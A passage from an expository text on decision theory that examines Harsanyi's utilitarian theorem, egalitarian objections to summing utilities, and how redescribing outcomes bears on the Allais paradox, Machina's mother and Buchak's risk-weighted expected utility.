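Vladimir Nesov, one of the commenters, rejected the fourth step because the ten people all live in the same world, and none of them is a whole outcome. An agent assigns utility to the whole world, so that number already reflects how the ten fare together. Possible future selves, by contrast, belong to different possible worlds, only one of which will be actual.

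Nesov pointed out that an agent could assign a utility of 100 to a world in which one person is fine and another suffers, and −10 to a world in which both are fine. These values are unpleasant, but an agent who maximises expected utility with them satisfies every axiom. So does an egalitarian who assigns 10 to the world in which ten people each have 10, and only 2 to the world in which one has 101 and the others have nothing.

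The comparison between 101 and 10 also has a different basis in the two cases. On a scale from 0 to 101, an outcome with a utility of 10 is by definition as good as a 10/101 chance (about 9.9%) of the best outcome, so the agent must prefer a 10% chance. Gambles of this kind do not establish whether a gain for one person makes up for losses to nine others.

Goetz thinks the analogy is clearer under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which all possible futures occur. A commenter replied that expected utility depends on the agent's own uncertainty, not on how often something happens across the branches of reality. An agent who knew exactly how every branch would turn out would have no uncertainty to average over. All the branches together would then be a single outcome, and the theorem would not tell the agent how to combine the values of the individual branches.

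### Independence for people

Another commenter, Wei Dai, identified independence as the axiom that causes the trouble. Applied to people instead of lotteries, it requires that whenever group A is better than group B, A together with some further people is better than B together with the same people. Someone who cares about equality has no reason to accept this. Suppose they prefer whichever group has the smaller gap between its best-off and worst-off members. They then prefer a group with utilities of 9 and 10 to a group with utilities of 2 and 4. If we add a person with a utility of 3 to each group, the gaps become 7 and 2, and the preference reverses.

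Samuelson defended independence by pointing out that a coin can't land both heads and tails. That defence doesn't apply here, because the extra person lives alongside the others. A commenter called gjm argued that independence begs the question even for lotteries, since it isn't obviously irrational to want less variation in the outcomes we face. If gjm is right, that casts doubt on expected utility theory without supporting its extension to people.

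Goetz also tried to make his argument without possible worlds. Suppose you have one balloon to give away each day. Veronica likes balloons slightly more than Betty does, and neither remembers who had the last one. You might want to give Betty a balloon on two days out of ten. Goetz says this violates independence, under which an 80% chance of giving the balloon to Veronica and a 20% chance of giving it to Betty can't be better than giving it to Veronica for certain.

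That is correct for a single balloon, if giving it to Veronica is the better outcome. But all ten days belong to one history, so two days out of ten is not a 20% probability. The axioms allow that history to have any utility, such as v² × b, where v is the number of balloons Veronica gets and b is the number Betty gets. This utility is 0 if Veronica gets all ten balloons and highest, at 147, if she gets seven and Betty gets three. As one commenter suggested, an agent with such preferences could keep count of the balloons and draw up a schedule without violating independence.

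### Aversion to risk in utility itself

A commenter suggested that people who want to spread utility evenly over their possible futures may have misidentified their utility function. Suppose someone takes u to be their utility but maximises the expectation of f(u), where f is an increasing function that flattens out as u rises, such as the logarithm. They will prefer an even spread of u. This person is maximising expected utility with f(u) as their utility function, though Goetz objected that they are not.

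Whether Goetz's question still arises depends on what u measures. If u is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, nobody who satisfies the axioms can be averse to risk in u. Someone who prefers the certain outcome to the 10% chance of 101 gives that outcome a utility above 10.1, not 10. But if u measures how good an outcome is for a person, on a scale we can establish without asking about gambles, we can ask whether it is rational to prefer a certain 10 units of goodness to a 10% chance of 101. According to one commenter, the economist Maurice Allais thought that any attitude to such risks should be allowed. The commenter added that this would make rational choice much harder, because it is far from obvious that people know their own attitudes to these risks.

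The same gap between utility and goodness appears if we grant Goetz all the axioms for distributions of people. The axioms then imply that we can rank distributions correctly by giving each person's situation a score, f, and averaging the scores, but they don't imply that f equals the person's welfare. If f is the square root of welfare, two people with 10 each have an average score of 3.16, while a person with 0 and a person with 20 have an average of 2.24. The equal distribution is therefore better, even though the ranking only averages scores. Views like this are called prioritarian because they give an improvement in welfare more importance when it goes to someone who is worse off.

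### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had already connected attitudes to risk with sums over people, using a premise that Goetz's argument lacks. Utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick assumed that we should add up well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for doing so.

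Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a fixed group of people and a social ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are overall. His theorem has three premises:

- Individual rationality: each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Social rationality: the social ranking satisfies them too.
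- Unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good socially. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is socially better.

Economists call the third premise the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the lotteries will turn out. Given all three premises, we can choose a utility function for each person so that the expectation of

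u₁(w) + u₂(w) + … + uₙ(w)

ranks lotteries exactly as the social ranking does. We can derive this in four steps:

1. By unanimity, two lotteries are equally good socially if they give each person the same expected utility. The social value of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
2. Suppose we toss a coin to choose between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility for the combination is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries. By social rationality, the combination's social value is also the average of the two social values. The same holds for weighted averages if the odds are uneven.
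3. So averaging two lists of utilities always averages their social values. A function with this property is a constant plus a fixed weight times each person's utility.
4. Unanimity lets us make every weight positive, because it is socially better to improve one person's prospects when nobody else minds. We can then multiply each person's utility by its weight, which is only a change of unit, and drop the constant.

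*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that most non-utilitarians would reject the first step, because they think a violation of human rights, for instance, could make a state worse even if everyone were indifferent.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't assume that the social ranking is separable across people. Schwarz points this out in an online post, *Harsanyi's trick*, by comparing the theorem with Debreu's, which assumes separability, so its sum is unsurprising. In Harsanyi's theorem, unanimity leads to additive independence across people, because everyone is indifferent between two lotteries when each person's own odds are the same in both.

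### Even odds of (0, 20) or (20, 0)

To show how the premises work together, the textbook compares two options. The first is a state in which two people each have a utility of 10, written (10, 10). The second is a fair coin toss between (0, 20), in which the first person has a utility of 0 and the second has 20, and (20, 0).

1. Each person's expected utility from the toss is 10. By individual rationality, both people are indifferent between the toss and (10, 10).
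2. By unanimity, the toss and (10, 10) are equally good socially.
3. Suppose that (0, 20) and (20, 0) are equally good, since they differ only in who has the 20. By social rationality, the toss is exactly as good as either of them.
4. Therefore (0, 20) is as good as (10, 10), and equality has no value of its own.

We can see what unanimity and social rationality contribute by comparing the sum with two rankings that favour equality.

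| Value of an option | (0, 20) | Coin toss | (10, 10) | Premise violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of utilities | 20 | 20 | 20 | None |
| Expected sum of the square roots of utilities | 4.47 | 4.47 | 6.32 | Unanimity |
| Sum of the square roots of expected utilities | 4.47 | 6.32 | 6.32 | Social rationality |

If we sum the square roots of people's utilities in each possible result and then average over the results, (10, 10) is better than the toss, although both people are indifferent between them. If we instead sum the square roots of people's expected utilities, the toss is as good as (10, 10) but better than either of its possible results. The value of the toss then can't be an expected utility, because an average can't be higher than every value being averaged.

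We can't avoid the conclusion by dropping only the assumption that individuals are rational. When a choice affects just one person and everyone else is indifferent, unanimity requires the social ranking to match that person's. If that person's preferences in such choices violated the axioms, so would the social ranking.

An agent who ranks lotteries over worlds by the expected sum of the square roots of people's utilities satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Expected utility theory therefore doesn't require us to sum the utilities themselves, even if we apply it both to each person and to society. That requirement follows only if we add a unanimity premise, which connects people's rankings of lotteries with the social ranking. Goetz's argument relies on an analogy instead of such a premise.

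### Units, observers and numbers of people

The theorem provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. We could double all of the second person's utilities without changing how that person ranks lotteries. State (0, 20) would become (0, 40), and its sum would be twice that of (20, 0). Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi therefore established at most a weighted sum of well-being. To get equal weights, we need a common unit and a further axiom that it doesn't matter who is who. The third step of the coin-toss example used both.

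Another of Harsanyi's arguments comes closer to Goetz's. An impartial observer compares worlds without knowing which person they will be, and has an equal chance of being each one. A world in which one person has 101 and nine have 0 gives the observer a 10% chance of 101, so an observer who maximises expected utility prefers it to a world in which all ten have 10. Averaging over people is legitimate here because the observer will be exactly one of them, so the possibilities exclude each other.

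The argument then needs the premise that one world is morally better than another whenever such an observer would prefer it. We can reject that premise because all ten people exist and nine of them really have nothing. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, but thought they would want the worst-off person to be as well off as possible. An observer who followed that rule would choose the world in which everyone has 10.

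Averages and sums can rank worlds differently when the number of people varies. A commenter on Goetz's post imagined a world where everyone is in agony, and a second world that contains the same people and many others whose agony is slightly less intense. The second world has the higher average, but the commenter thought it absurd to call it better. Another commenter replied that anyone who had to live as an average person in one of these worlds would choose the second. This reply takes the observer's point of view and leaves out the greater total suffering in the second world.

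Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this dispute because it assumes a fixed population. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, extend the approach to populations of different sizes and arrive at total utility rather than average utility. They derive the claim that the social ranking maximises expected utility from weaker axioms, including one that says an option is better if it would be better however the uncertainty turned out.

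### Do the utilities measure well-being?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the numbers summed in the theorem represent preferences among gambles. If people prefer what is better for them, both scales must rank outcomes in the same order, but the intervals between outcomes can differ.

For example, suppose we can measure well-being independently, and that everyone is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of their well-being.

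| World | Well-being | Total well-being | Utilities | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Equal | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

A utilitarian prefers the unequal world, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal one. On this scale of well-being, his conclusion is a form of prioritarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report that Sen called one of Harsanyi's results "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without examining it further.

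Harsanyi replied that Sen's proposal was a "camouflage operation". If we would always choose the policy with the greatest sum of utilities, he saw nothing to gain by refusing to call those utilities welfare. Sen answered the demand for a different measure by appealing to introspection. In an imaginary dialogue, Sen's character says his numbers reflect his own view of people's welfare levels and the gaps between them, and admits he can't derive the numbers from anyone's behaviour.

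Greaves defends Harsanyi without requiring a measurement procedure for every quantity. She argues that before decision theory, utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but their use of words like "well-being" didn't settle which of several numerical scales they meant. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore entitled to choose a precise scale and ask whether utilitarianism is true on it. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi didn't confuse utility with some other well-defined quantity, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word.

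In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome gives a more direct reason for using this scale. He takes each person's ranking to be about what is better for them, not what they prefer. He argues that our idea of an amount of good comes from weighing goods against one another, which we do when we compare possible results of a gamble. If a gain on heads exactly makes up for a loss on tails, it is natural to say that the gain and the loss are equally large. A commenter on Goetz's post reports that Weymark concluded that Broome's argument doesn't quite work. Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Broome also proved a version of the theorem that uses Jeffrey's decision theory.

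Whatever we call the numbers, the premises limit how much importance we can give to equality. In the table, they require society to add the square roots of well-being. Someone who wants to give the worse-off more priority, perhaps by adding fourth roots, must reject a premise. If people were indifferent to risks in well-being, the same premises would require society to add well-being itself and choose the unequal world. On these premises, how much total well-being society should give up for equality depends on how cautious people are about their own prospects. Critics can reasonably ask why it should depend on this, since someone may accept large risks for themselves without thinking that others should bear large losses for their benefit.

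### Equality and unanimity over lotteries

Many egalitarians respond by rejecting the unanimity premise. They can accept it for known outcomes but not for lotteries. In the coin-toss example, they hold that the toss is worse than (10, 10), even though both people are indifferent between the two. The toss is certain to leave one person with 20 and the other with 0, and neither person's expected utility reflects that inequality.

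Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve support this position by arguing that we should decide as we would with full information. If we knew how the coin would land, we would be choosing between (10, 10) and an unequal state, and an egalitarian would choose (10, 10) in either case. From the result we would learn only who would lose, which doesn't matter to an impartial egalitarian.

This position can give worse prospects to the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the coin toss is between (0, 38) and (38, 0). Each person's expected utility is now 19, so both strongly prefer the toss to (10, 10). An egalitarian who adds the square roots of utilities still rejects it, because either outcome scores √38, or about 6.16, while (10, 10) scores about 6.32. Defenders of unanimity ask for whose sake the egalitarian refuses the toss when both people prefer it. The egalitarian can answer that one of them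 will end up with nothing, and that having had a good chance won't improve that person's life.

Equality may also appeal to people partly because they are thinking about money. If an extra £1,000 helps a poor person more than a rich one, a sum of utilities already favours giving it to the poor person. One of Goetz's critics suspected that people count this effect a second time when they object to unequal utilities. That would explain some egalitarian intuitions, but an egalitarian can understand the difference between money and utility and still care about how utility is distributed.

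Broome offers a way to keep both unanimity and a concern for equality. He thinks that inequality is bad when it is unfair, and that unfairness is bad for the person who suffers it. If so, each person's utility must take into account any unfairness they suffer. Suppose that the loser's unfair treatment lowers their utility from 0 to −4. The unequal states are then (−4, 20) and (20, −4), and each person's expected utility from the toss falls to 8. Both people now have a reason to prefer (10, 10), which also has the higher sum. Broome's approach doesn't help egalitarians who think that inequality can make a world worse without being worse for anyone in it.

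*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a decision-maker's preferences come close enough to respecting unanimity, their utility function must be close to a weighted sum of the individual utilities. An egalitarian who treats (0, 20) as much worse than (10, 10) must therefore be willing to overrule unanimous preferences by a substantial margin.

Unanimity is also less convincing when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose two people who would otherwise have 10 each can make a bet that gives 20 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 18, so both want to bet. But they can't both be right about the odds, and they agree to bet only because at least one of them is wrong. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont have argued that we should defer to people's tastes but need not defer to their factual beliefs. The original theorem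 avoids this problem by using lotteries with known probabilities. An online post about a later theorem, *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, objects that in real decisions we often have no idea what the probabilities are.

People may also be unable to compare some lotteries, which violates completeness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies how to combine such preferences across people. A single utility function can't represent them, so each person has a set of utility functions, and one lottery is better for the person only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The paper identifies ways to combine these sets into a social ranking while respecting forms of unanimity.

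Other critics keep unanimity and reject social rationality. Harsanyi held that society must be at least as rational as its members and so must satisfy independence. *Fairness and utilitarianism without independence* argues that we shouldn't derive the rules for social decisions from the behaviour of individuals. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a fair coin to decide who gets a benefit can be better than giving it to either person outright. Whether this judgment violates independence depends on whether the outcomes include the fairness of the toss.

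## What has to be included in an outcome

An expected utility is only as reliable as the list of outcomes used to calculate it. Even when all the probabilities are right, leaving out something much simpler than the fairness of a coin toss can also lead to bad advice.

### Insuring a house

Suppose a homeowner has a total wealth of 1,000, including a house worth 900 that has a 1% chance of burning down. An insurance policy costs 15 and pays 900 after a fire. The homeowner's utility is the natural logarithm of their total wealth. A second person has the same utility function and 1,000 that is not at risk. If they buy the same policy, they are betting that the homeowner's house will burn down.

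| | Wealth if no fire (99%) | Wealth if fire (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner, with the policy | 985 | 985 | 6.893 |
| Homeowner, without it | 1,000 | 100 | 6.885 |
| Person with a safe 1,000, with the contract | 985 | 1,885 | 6.899 |
| Person with a safe 1,000, without it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.908 |

The contract pays 9 on average, so each of them would lose 6 on average by buying it. The homeowner should still buy it, because the money arrives when they have little else, but the other person should refuse.

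An adviser who describes the outcomes as "lose 15" and "gain 885", and adds them to a wealth of 1,000, will give the homeowner the advice that suits the other person. The homeowner should pay up to about 22.8 for the policy, but the adviser will recommend it only below about 6.4, so the advice is wrong at every price in between.

The adviser valued the payout without accounting for the fire that occurs in every history where the homeowner receives it. If we average over those histories, as Jeffrey's axiom requires, the owner's utility after the payout is log 985, or 6.893. The adviser used log 1,885, or 7.542. Exponential utility allows an agent to ignore independent payments, but it wouldn't justify this omission, because the payout and the loss of the house depend on the same fire.

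### Savage's small worlds

No one can list everything that might matter to them, so every practical model leaves something out. In Savage's theory, an agent can't control the state of the world, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. Savage called a simplified decision problem a small world and the complete problem the grand world. A state in the small world, such as "there is a fire", covers many detailed states. An outcome such as "wealth of 985" is really a gamble over many complete histories, in some of which the owner is healthy and in others ill.

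We can say when the two models agree. Let U(f, s) be the average utility of the complete histories that could follow if the agent chooses act f and the small-world state is s. If the states don't depend on the act, the true expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ P(s) · U(f, s), adding over the small-world states s.

If U(f, s) is the same for every act and state that lead to the same simplified outcome, we can use this number as the outcome's utility, and each act has the same expected utility in both models. A state can also add a fixed amount to the utility of every outcome without changing the ranking of acts, since the amount is the same for all acts.

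The adviser's model fails this test. If the homeowner doesn't buy the policy, the adviser records "no gain or loss" whether or not there is a fire. But the homeowner's utility is 6.908 without a fire and 4.605 with one, so no single number is right for both.

To check a simplified model this way, we need the average utilities from the complete model, which we were trying to avoid calculating by simplifying. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, point out that real agents can rarely describe outcomes in enough detail, and that without that detail, a choice that maximises expected utility in the small world may not maximise it in the grand world.

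Checking the small world for inconsistencies won't always reveal the problem. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a taxi voucher has a utility of 2 for someone if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. A gamble that gives r vouchers if it rains and d if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2r + 0.5 × d, or r + d/2. If we instead leave the weather out of the outcomes, give every voucher a utility of 1.5, and set the probability of rain at 2/3, the expected utility is 2/3 × 1.5r + 1/3 × 1.5d, which is again r + d/2.

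The simplified model is right about every gamble over vouchers, but its probability of rain is wrong. If we use that probability for small bets in cash, which is worth the same in any weather, we will recommend a bet that pays £3 if it rains over one that pays £4 if it is dry. Savage recognised that a small world could look consistent and still give the wrong probabilities. He thought this would rarely mislead anyone, but he couldn't find a practical test to rule it out.

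Bradley and Stefánsson think Jeffrey's theory has an advantage here because it gives an agent the same answer however they divide up the possibilities. But the agent still has to get the averages right. A homeowner who valued the payout at log 1,885 would make the same mistake under Jeffrey's theory.

### Allais's urn and Machina's mother

In the insurance example, everyone can agree that the house belongs in the outcome. What to include is less clear in a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which someone draws a ball from an urn containing 80 red balls, 19 green balls and 1 blue ball. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

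| Option | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose B and C. A and B will probably both pay nothing, so a 19% chance of £1,200 looks better than a 20% chance of £1,000. But C guarantees £1,000, and it seems foolish to risk getting nothing for an extra £200.

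No utilities for amounts of money can make both choices maximise expected utility:

1. If B is better than A, then 0.19 · u(£1,200) + 0.01 · u(£0) > 0.2 · u(£1,000). We have subtracted 0.8 · u(£0) from both sides.
2. If C is better than D, then 0.2 · u(£1,000) > 0.19 · u(£1,200) + 0.01 · u(£0). This time we have subtracted 0.8 · u(£1,000).
3. These inequalities contradict each other.

The two choices differ only in what happens when the ball is red, and within each choice the red ball pays the same whichever option the person takes. Under independence, the red-ball payoff should therefore not affect either choice, and without that payoff A is identical to C and B to D. We can't explain the pattern by saying that each extra pound matters less to richer people, because the derivation works for any u.

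Allais offered his problem as an argument about "the rational man", as Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox*, and not only as a report of how people behave.

The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over giving it to Abbie, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either outright. If the outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", with utilities a and b, the toss has an expected utility of (a + b)/2. The average of two numbers can't be higher than both, so her preferences don't maximise expected utility. Diamond's objection to Harsanyi's theorem has the same structure.

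### Adding disappointment or fairness

The textbook responds by checking whether the outcomes include everything the person cares about. Someone who draws the blue ball gets nothing whether they chose B or D. But if they chose D, they may feel terrible about having turned down a certain £1,000, whereas if they chose B, they always knew that getting nothing was likely.

Suppose money has utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for £1,000 and 1.2 for £1,200. Without disappointment, B has a higher expected utility than A (0.228 against 0.2), but D also has a higher expected utility than C (1.028 against 1). Now suppose disappointment lowers the utility of drawing a blue ball by 3 after choosing D and by 0.1 after choosing B. The expected utility of D falls to 0.998 and that of B to 0.227, so choosing B and C now maximises expected utility.

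With these utilities for money, disappointment after D has to lower utility by more than 2.8. That would be an extraordinary amount, almost three times the difference in utility between winning £1,000 and winning nothing. But if the extra £200 matters less to the person, so that £1,200 has a utility of 1.06, a reduction of more than 0.14 is enough.

Disappointment can't be the whole explanation. Schwarz imagines someone near the end of their life whose children will receive the money. The draw will take place after their death, and nobody will tell the children about it. No one will feel disappointed, but the person might still choose B and C because they dislike unnecessary risk. We could then record in the outcomes of D that the person took a risk they could have avoided. This is true whichever ball comes up, so it lowers the utility of all three outcomes. A reduction of just over 0.028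 in each is enough to make C preferable to D. The outcomes of B don't need this reduction, because A was risky as well.

We can include how the mother decided in the outcome. Suppose giving the treat directly to Abbie has a utility of 0, giving it directly to Ben has a utility of 1, and a fair toss adds f to either result. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 + f, so she should toss the coin if f is more than 0.5. In general, the toss is better only if its fairness adds more than half the difference in utility between her two direct options.

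The fuller description also explains why she stops after one toss. If an outcome included only who gets the treat, she would face the same choice after the coin landed heads as before, and the preference that led her to toss once should lead her to toss again. But giving Abbie the treat now means giving it to the winner of a fair toss, which was not possible before the toss.

### Does redescription make the axioms empty?

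If we may add anything to an outcome, we can apparently excuse any choice. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine redescribing outcomes as a way to defend the ordering of preferences as well as expected utility. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. If we count "juice when the alternative was tea" and "juice when the alternative was coffee" as different outcomes, the cycle disappears.

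In *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposes that two outcomes may count as different only if it is rational to have a preference between them. The mother can distinguish a treat that Ben won in a fair toss from one she gave him without a toss, because it is rational to care about fairness. The person choosing drinks can't appeal to what the alternative was unless that alternative gives them a reason to value the juice differently.

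Under Broome's rule, the axioms again rule out some preferences, but to apply them we must now decide what it is rational to care about. In Allais's problem, if it is irrational to mind an avoidable risk in itself, getting nothing after choosing B and getting nothing after choosing D are the same outcome for the dying parent, and the parent has violated independence. If it is rational, they are different outcomes and the parent has not violated independence. People can therefore accept the rule and still disagree about Allais's choices.

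We can also limit redescription with evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that we could balance how well a description fits one choice against how simple it makes the person's preferences as a whole. If it takes a disappointment of 2.8 to justify someone's choice of C, that person should also try hard to avoid other near misses. If they enter raffles and never think about the number next to theirs, disappointment is a poor explanation of their choice.

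Schwarz accepts that the expected utility rule doesn't forbid any behaviour by itself, but thinks this is true of many respectable scientific theories, which scientists can test only together with other assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players at the world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are, and we can then show that a particular move fails to maximise expected utility. Others treat the rule mainly as a way to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires, in which case it doesn't need to forbid anything.

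Economists often assign utility only to material goods, because this lets them derive claims about markets, such as the law of demand. On that approach, the mother does violate expected utility theory. Schwarz regards this as a different project from describing how beliefs and desires of any kind relate to choice.

### Lotteries that cannot exist

Richer outcomes create a technical problem even if we know which additions are legitimate. Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is choosing a drink for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The theorem then requires the person to have preferences about an act that leads to this outcome when the weather is cold.

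The outcomes that would accommodate the preferences of the mother and Allais have the same problem. Savage's theory would have to include an act that results in "Ben wins the treat in a fair toss" however the coin lands, but a toss that Ben is certain to win isn't fair. It would also have to include an act that guarantees "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk", but someone who is certain to get nothing hasn't taken a risk.

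Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a similar problem. To measure the mother's utilities, we would ask how she ranks a lottery between "Abbie gets the treat without any lottery" and "Ben gets the treat without any lottery", but no such lottery can exist because both outcomes rule out a lottery.

Independence has convincing counterexamples when outcomes are simple, and making them more detailed helps but requires the agent to rank impossible acts. The philosopher James Dreier has argued that this isn't so serious, but Schwarz thinks it deprives us of a popular way to define utility and a popular argument for maximising expected utility. The problem also affects Harsanyi's theorem if people care about how an outcome comes about, since the theorem assumes that they can rank all lotteries.

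Jeffrey's theory avoids the difficulty because it uses "or" instead of lotteries. "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery or Ben gets it without a lottery" makes sense, and the mother can judge how good it would be. The drawback is that her ranking of propositions may not determine a unique set of probabilities and desirabilities.

Some additions to an outcome cause problems for any theory of this kind. In one of Schwarz's exercises, a person wants to be free from pain, but wants even more not to maximise expected utility. They are considering whether to bang their head against a wall. Suppose avoiding pain is worth 1 and failing to maximise is worth 2.

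- If sitting still is the only option that maximises expected utility, it is worth 1, while banging their head is worth 2.
- If banging their head is the only such option, it is worth 0, while sitting still is worth 3.
- If both options maximise expected utility, sitting still is worth 1 and banging their head is worth 0, so they aren't equally good after all.

Each assumption contradicts itself, so this person can't get any advice from expected utility theory. An outcome can't always include a fact about which option has the highest expected utility.

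### Valuing what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the outcomes need more detail, but object to adding "fairly" or "with regret" as a label. A label doesn't explain what about the lottery makes its result better. This approach would also need one label for Allais's choices and a different one for Diamond's. They instead extend Jeffrey's theory to propositions about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

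In the simplest version, a possibility is a pair of worlds. The first is the actual world, and the second is the world that would have been actual under some supposition, such as the coin landing the other way. The agent assigns a probability and a utility to each pair. The desirability of any proposition is the average utility of the pairs in which it is true, so Jeffrey's axiom still holds.

Bradley and Stefánsson use Diamond's choice between two patients who both need a kidney, but the idea also applies to the two children. If we ignore the mother's slight preference for Ben, her values might be as follows.

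| What happens | If the coin had landed the other way | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Abbie gets the treat | Ben would have got it | 1 |
| Ben gets the treat | Abbie would have got it | 1 |
| Abbie gets the treat | Abbie would still have got it | 0 |
| Ben gets the treat | Ben would still have got it | 0 |

Tossing the coin leads to one of the first two possibilities and has a desirability of 1. Giving the treat to either child leads to one of the last two, whichever way the coin would have landed, and has a desirability of 0. In Allais's problem, winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if a different choice would have guaranteed a prize.

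This approach treats regret and fairness as two cases of caring about what might have been. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that the explanation is only partial, because it doesn't show why people care about missed opportunities or why a fair chance has moral value. The approach also lets the agent assign any utilities to the pairs, so we still need something like Broome's rule to criticise a strange concern with what might have been.

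Bradley and Stefánsson's theory also separates two principles that other writers have often treated as one. Ethical actualism, as they call it, is the principle that only what actually happens matters, and Samuelson's coin-toss defence of independence relies on it. Separability is the principle that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails.

An agent can accept separability and reject ethical actualism. Suppose a mother values each child's getting the treat on each side of the coin, even the side that doesn't come up, and values it more if the child is Ben. She would rather give Ben the treat than toss the coin, and would rather toss the coin than give Abbie the treat, so the toss isn't better than both alternatives. But if the coin lands heads and Abbie gets the treat, the mother is still glad that Ben would have got it on tails.

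Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, within their framework, maximising expected utility requires both principles. They also show that separability implausibly implies that what would happen under one supposition is probabilistically independent of what would happen under any incompatible supposition. But suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. If I learn that I would win by opening the left box, I can infer that I would lose by opening the right one.

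They conclude that rationality doesn't require us to maximise expected utility. A follower of Savage could reply that the states in this example should specify which box contains the prize. Each state would then determine what happens if the agent opens either box. This reply works for the boxes, but it again depends on finding the right description before applying the theory.

### Changing the decision rule

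The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes as they are and changes how the agent combines their utilities. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), winning nothing has the same utility whichever option leads to it, but how much it contributes to an option's value depends on that option's other possible outcomes.

To calculate an option's risk-weighted expected utility, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function representing the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for the three amounts of money, the values of Allais's options are as follows.

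| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.2² × 1 = 0.040 |
| B | 0.228 | 0.19² × 1.2 = 0.043 |
| C | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| D | 1.028 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.19² × 0.2 = 0.987 |

The cautious agent chooses B and C without any disappointment. Reducing the chance of at least £1,000 from 100% to 99% lowers its weight by about 0.02, while reducing it from 20% to 19% lowers its weight by only about 0.004. The agent therefore treats an extra 1% chance of getting nothing as more serious when it would otherwise be certain to get at least £1,000.

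Buchak's rule can't justify the preference of Machina's mother for the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the risk-weighted value of a lottery can never exceed the value of its best prize, so a toss can't be better than both direct options. Bottomley and Williamson's alternative rule, which the encyclopedia also describes, can't justify her preference either, because it requires an agent who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either of them and a lottery over the two. Someone who uses one of these rules to justify Allais's choices still has to include fairness in the outcomes to justify the mother's.

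We can also translate a new rule back into expected utility. In Buchak's theory, with the numbers above, D is worth 0.041 less than its expected utility. If we subtract 0.041 from the utility of each of D's outcomes to account for the risk, D's expected utility becomes 0.987, the value Buchak's theory gives it. The same method works for any rule that gives each option a number, so again we learn little from the fact that a suitable redescription exists.

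In an online post, Schwarz says he would keep the simple rule and constrain the utility function instead. He notes that Richard Pettigrew has restated Buchak's model in this way. He also reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call building models of regret this way "utterly unpractical". Schwarz concedes that they may be right about some applications. An economist predicting choices among investments may find one function r much easier to estimate than a separate utility for every combination of money and risk.

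### Snapshots and whole histories

How much of the past an outcome should include matters most in arguments about agents who seem to trade in circles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They start with C and pay a penny to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. They now have C again and are three pence poorer.

An agent who looks ahead can avoid this loss. They know that they would make the third exchange, so continuing after the first would leave them with C, and they prefer to stop at B. But a different series of offers leads them to a dominated choice. They can take A minus a penny now, or wait. If they wait, they can take B or wait again, and at the end they can choose between C and A. They would choose C at the end, so they would take B at the second stage. They prefer A minus a penny to B, so they take it immediately, although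 they could have kept the penny by waiting twice and then choosing A.

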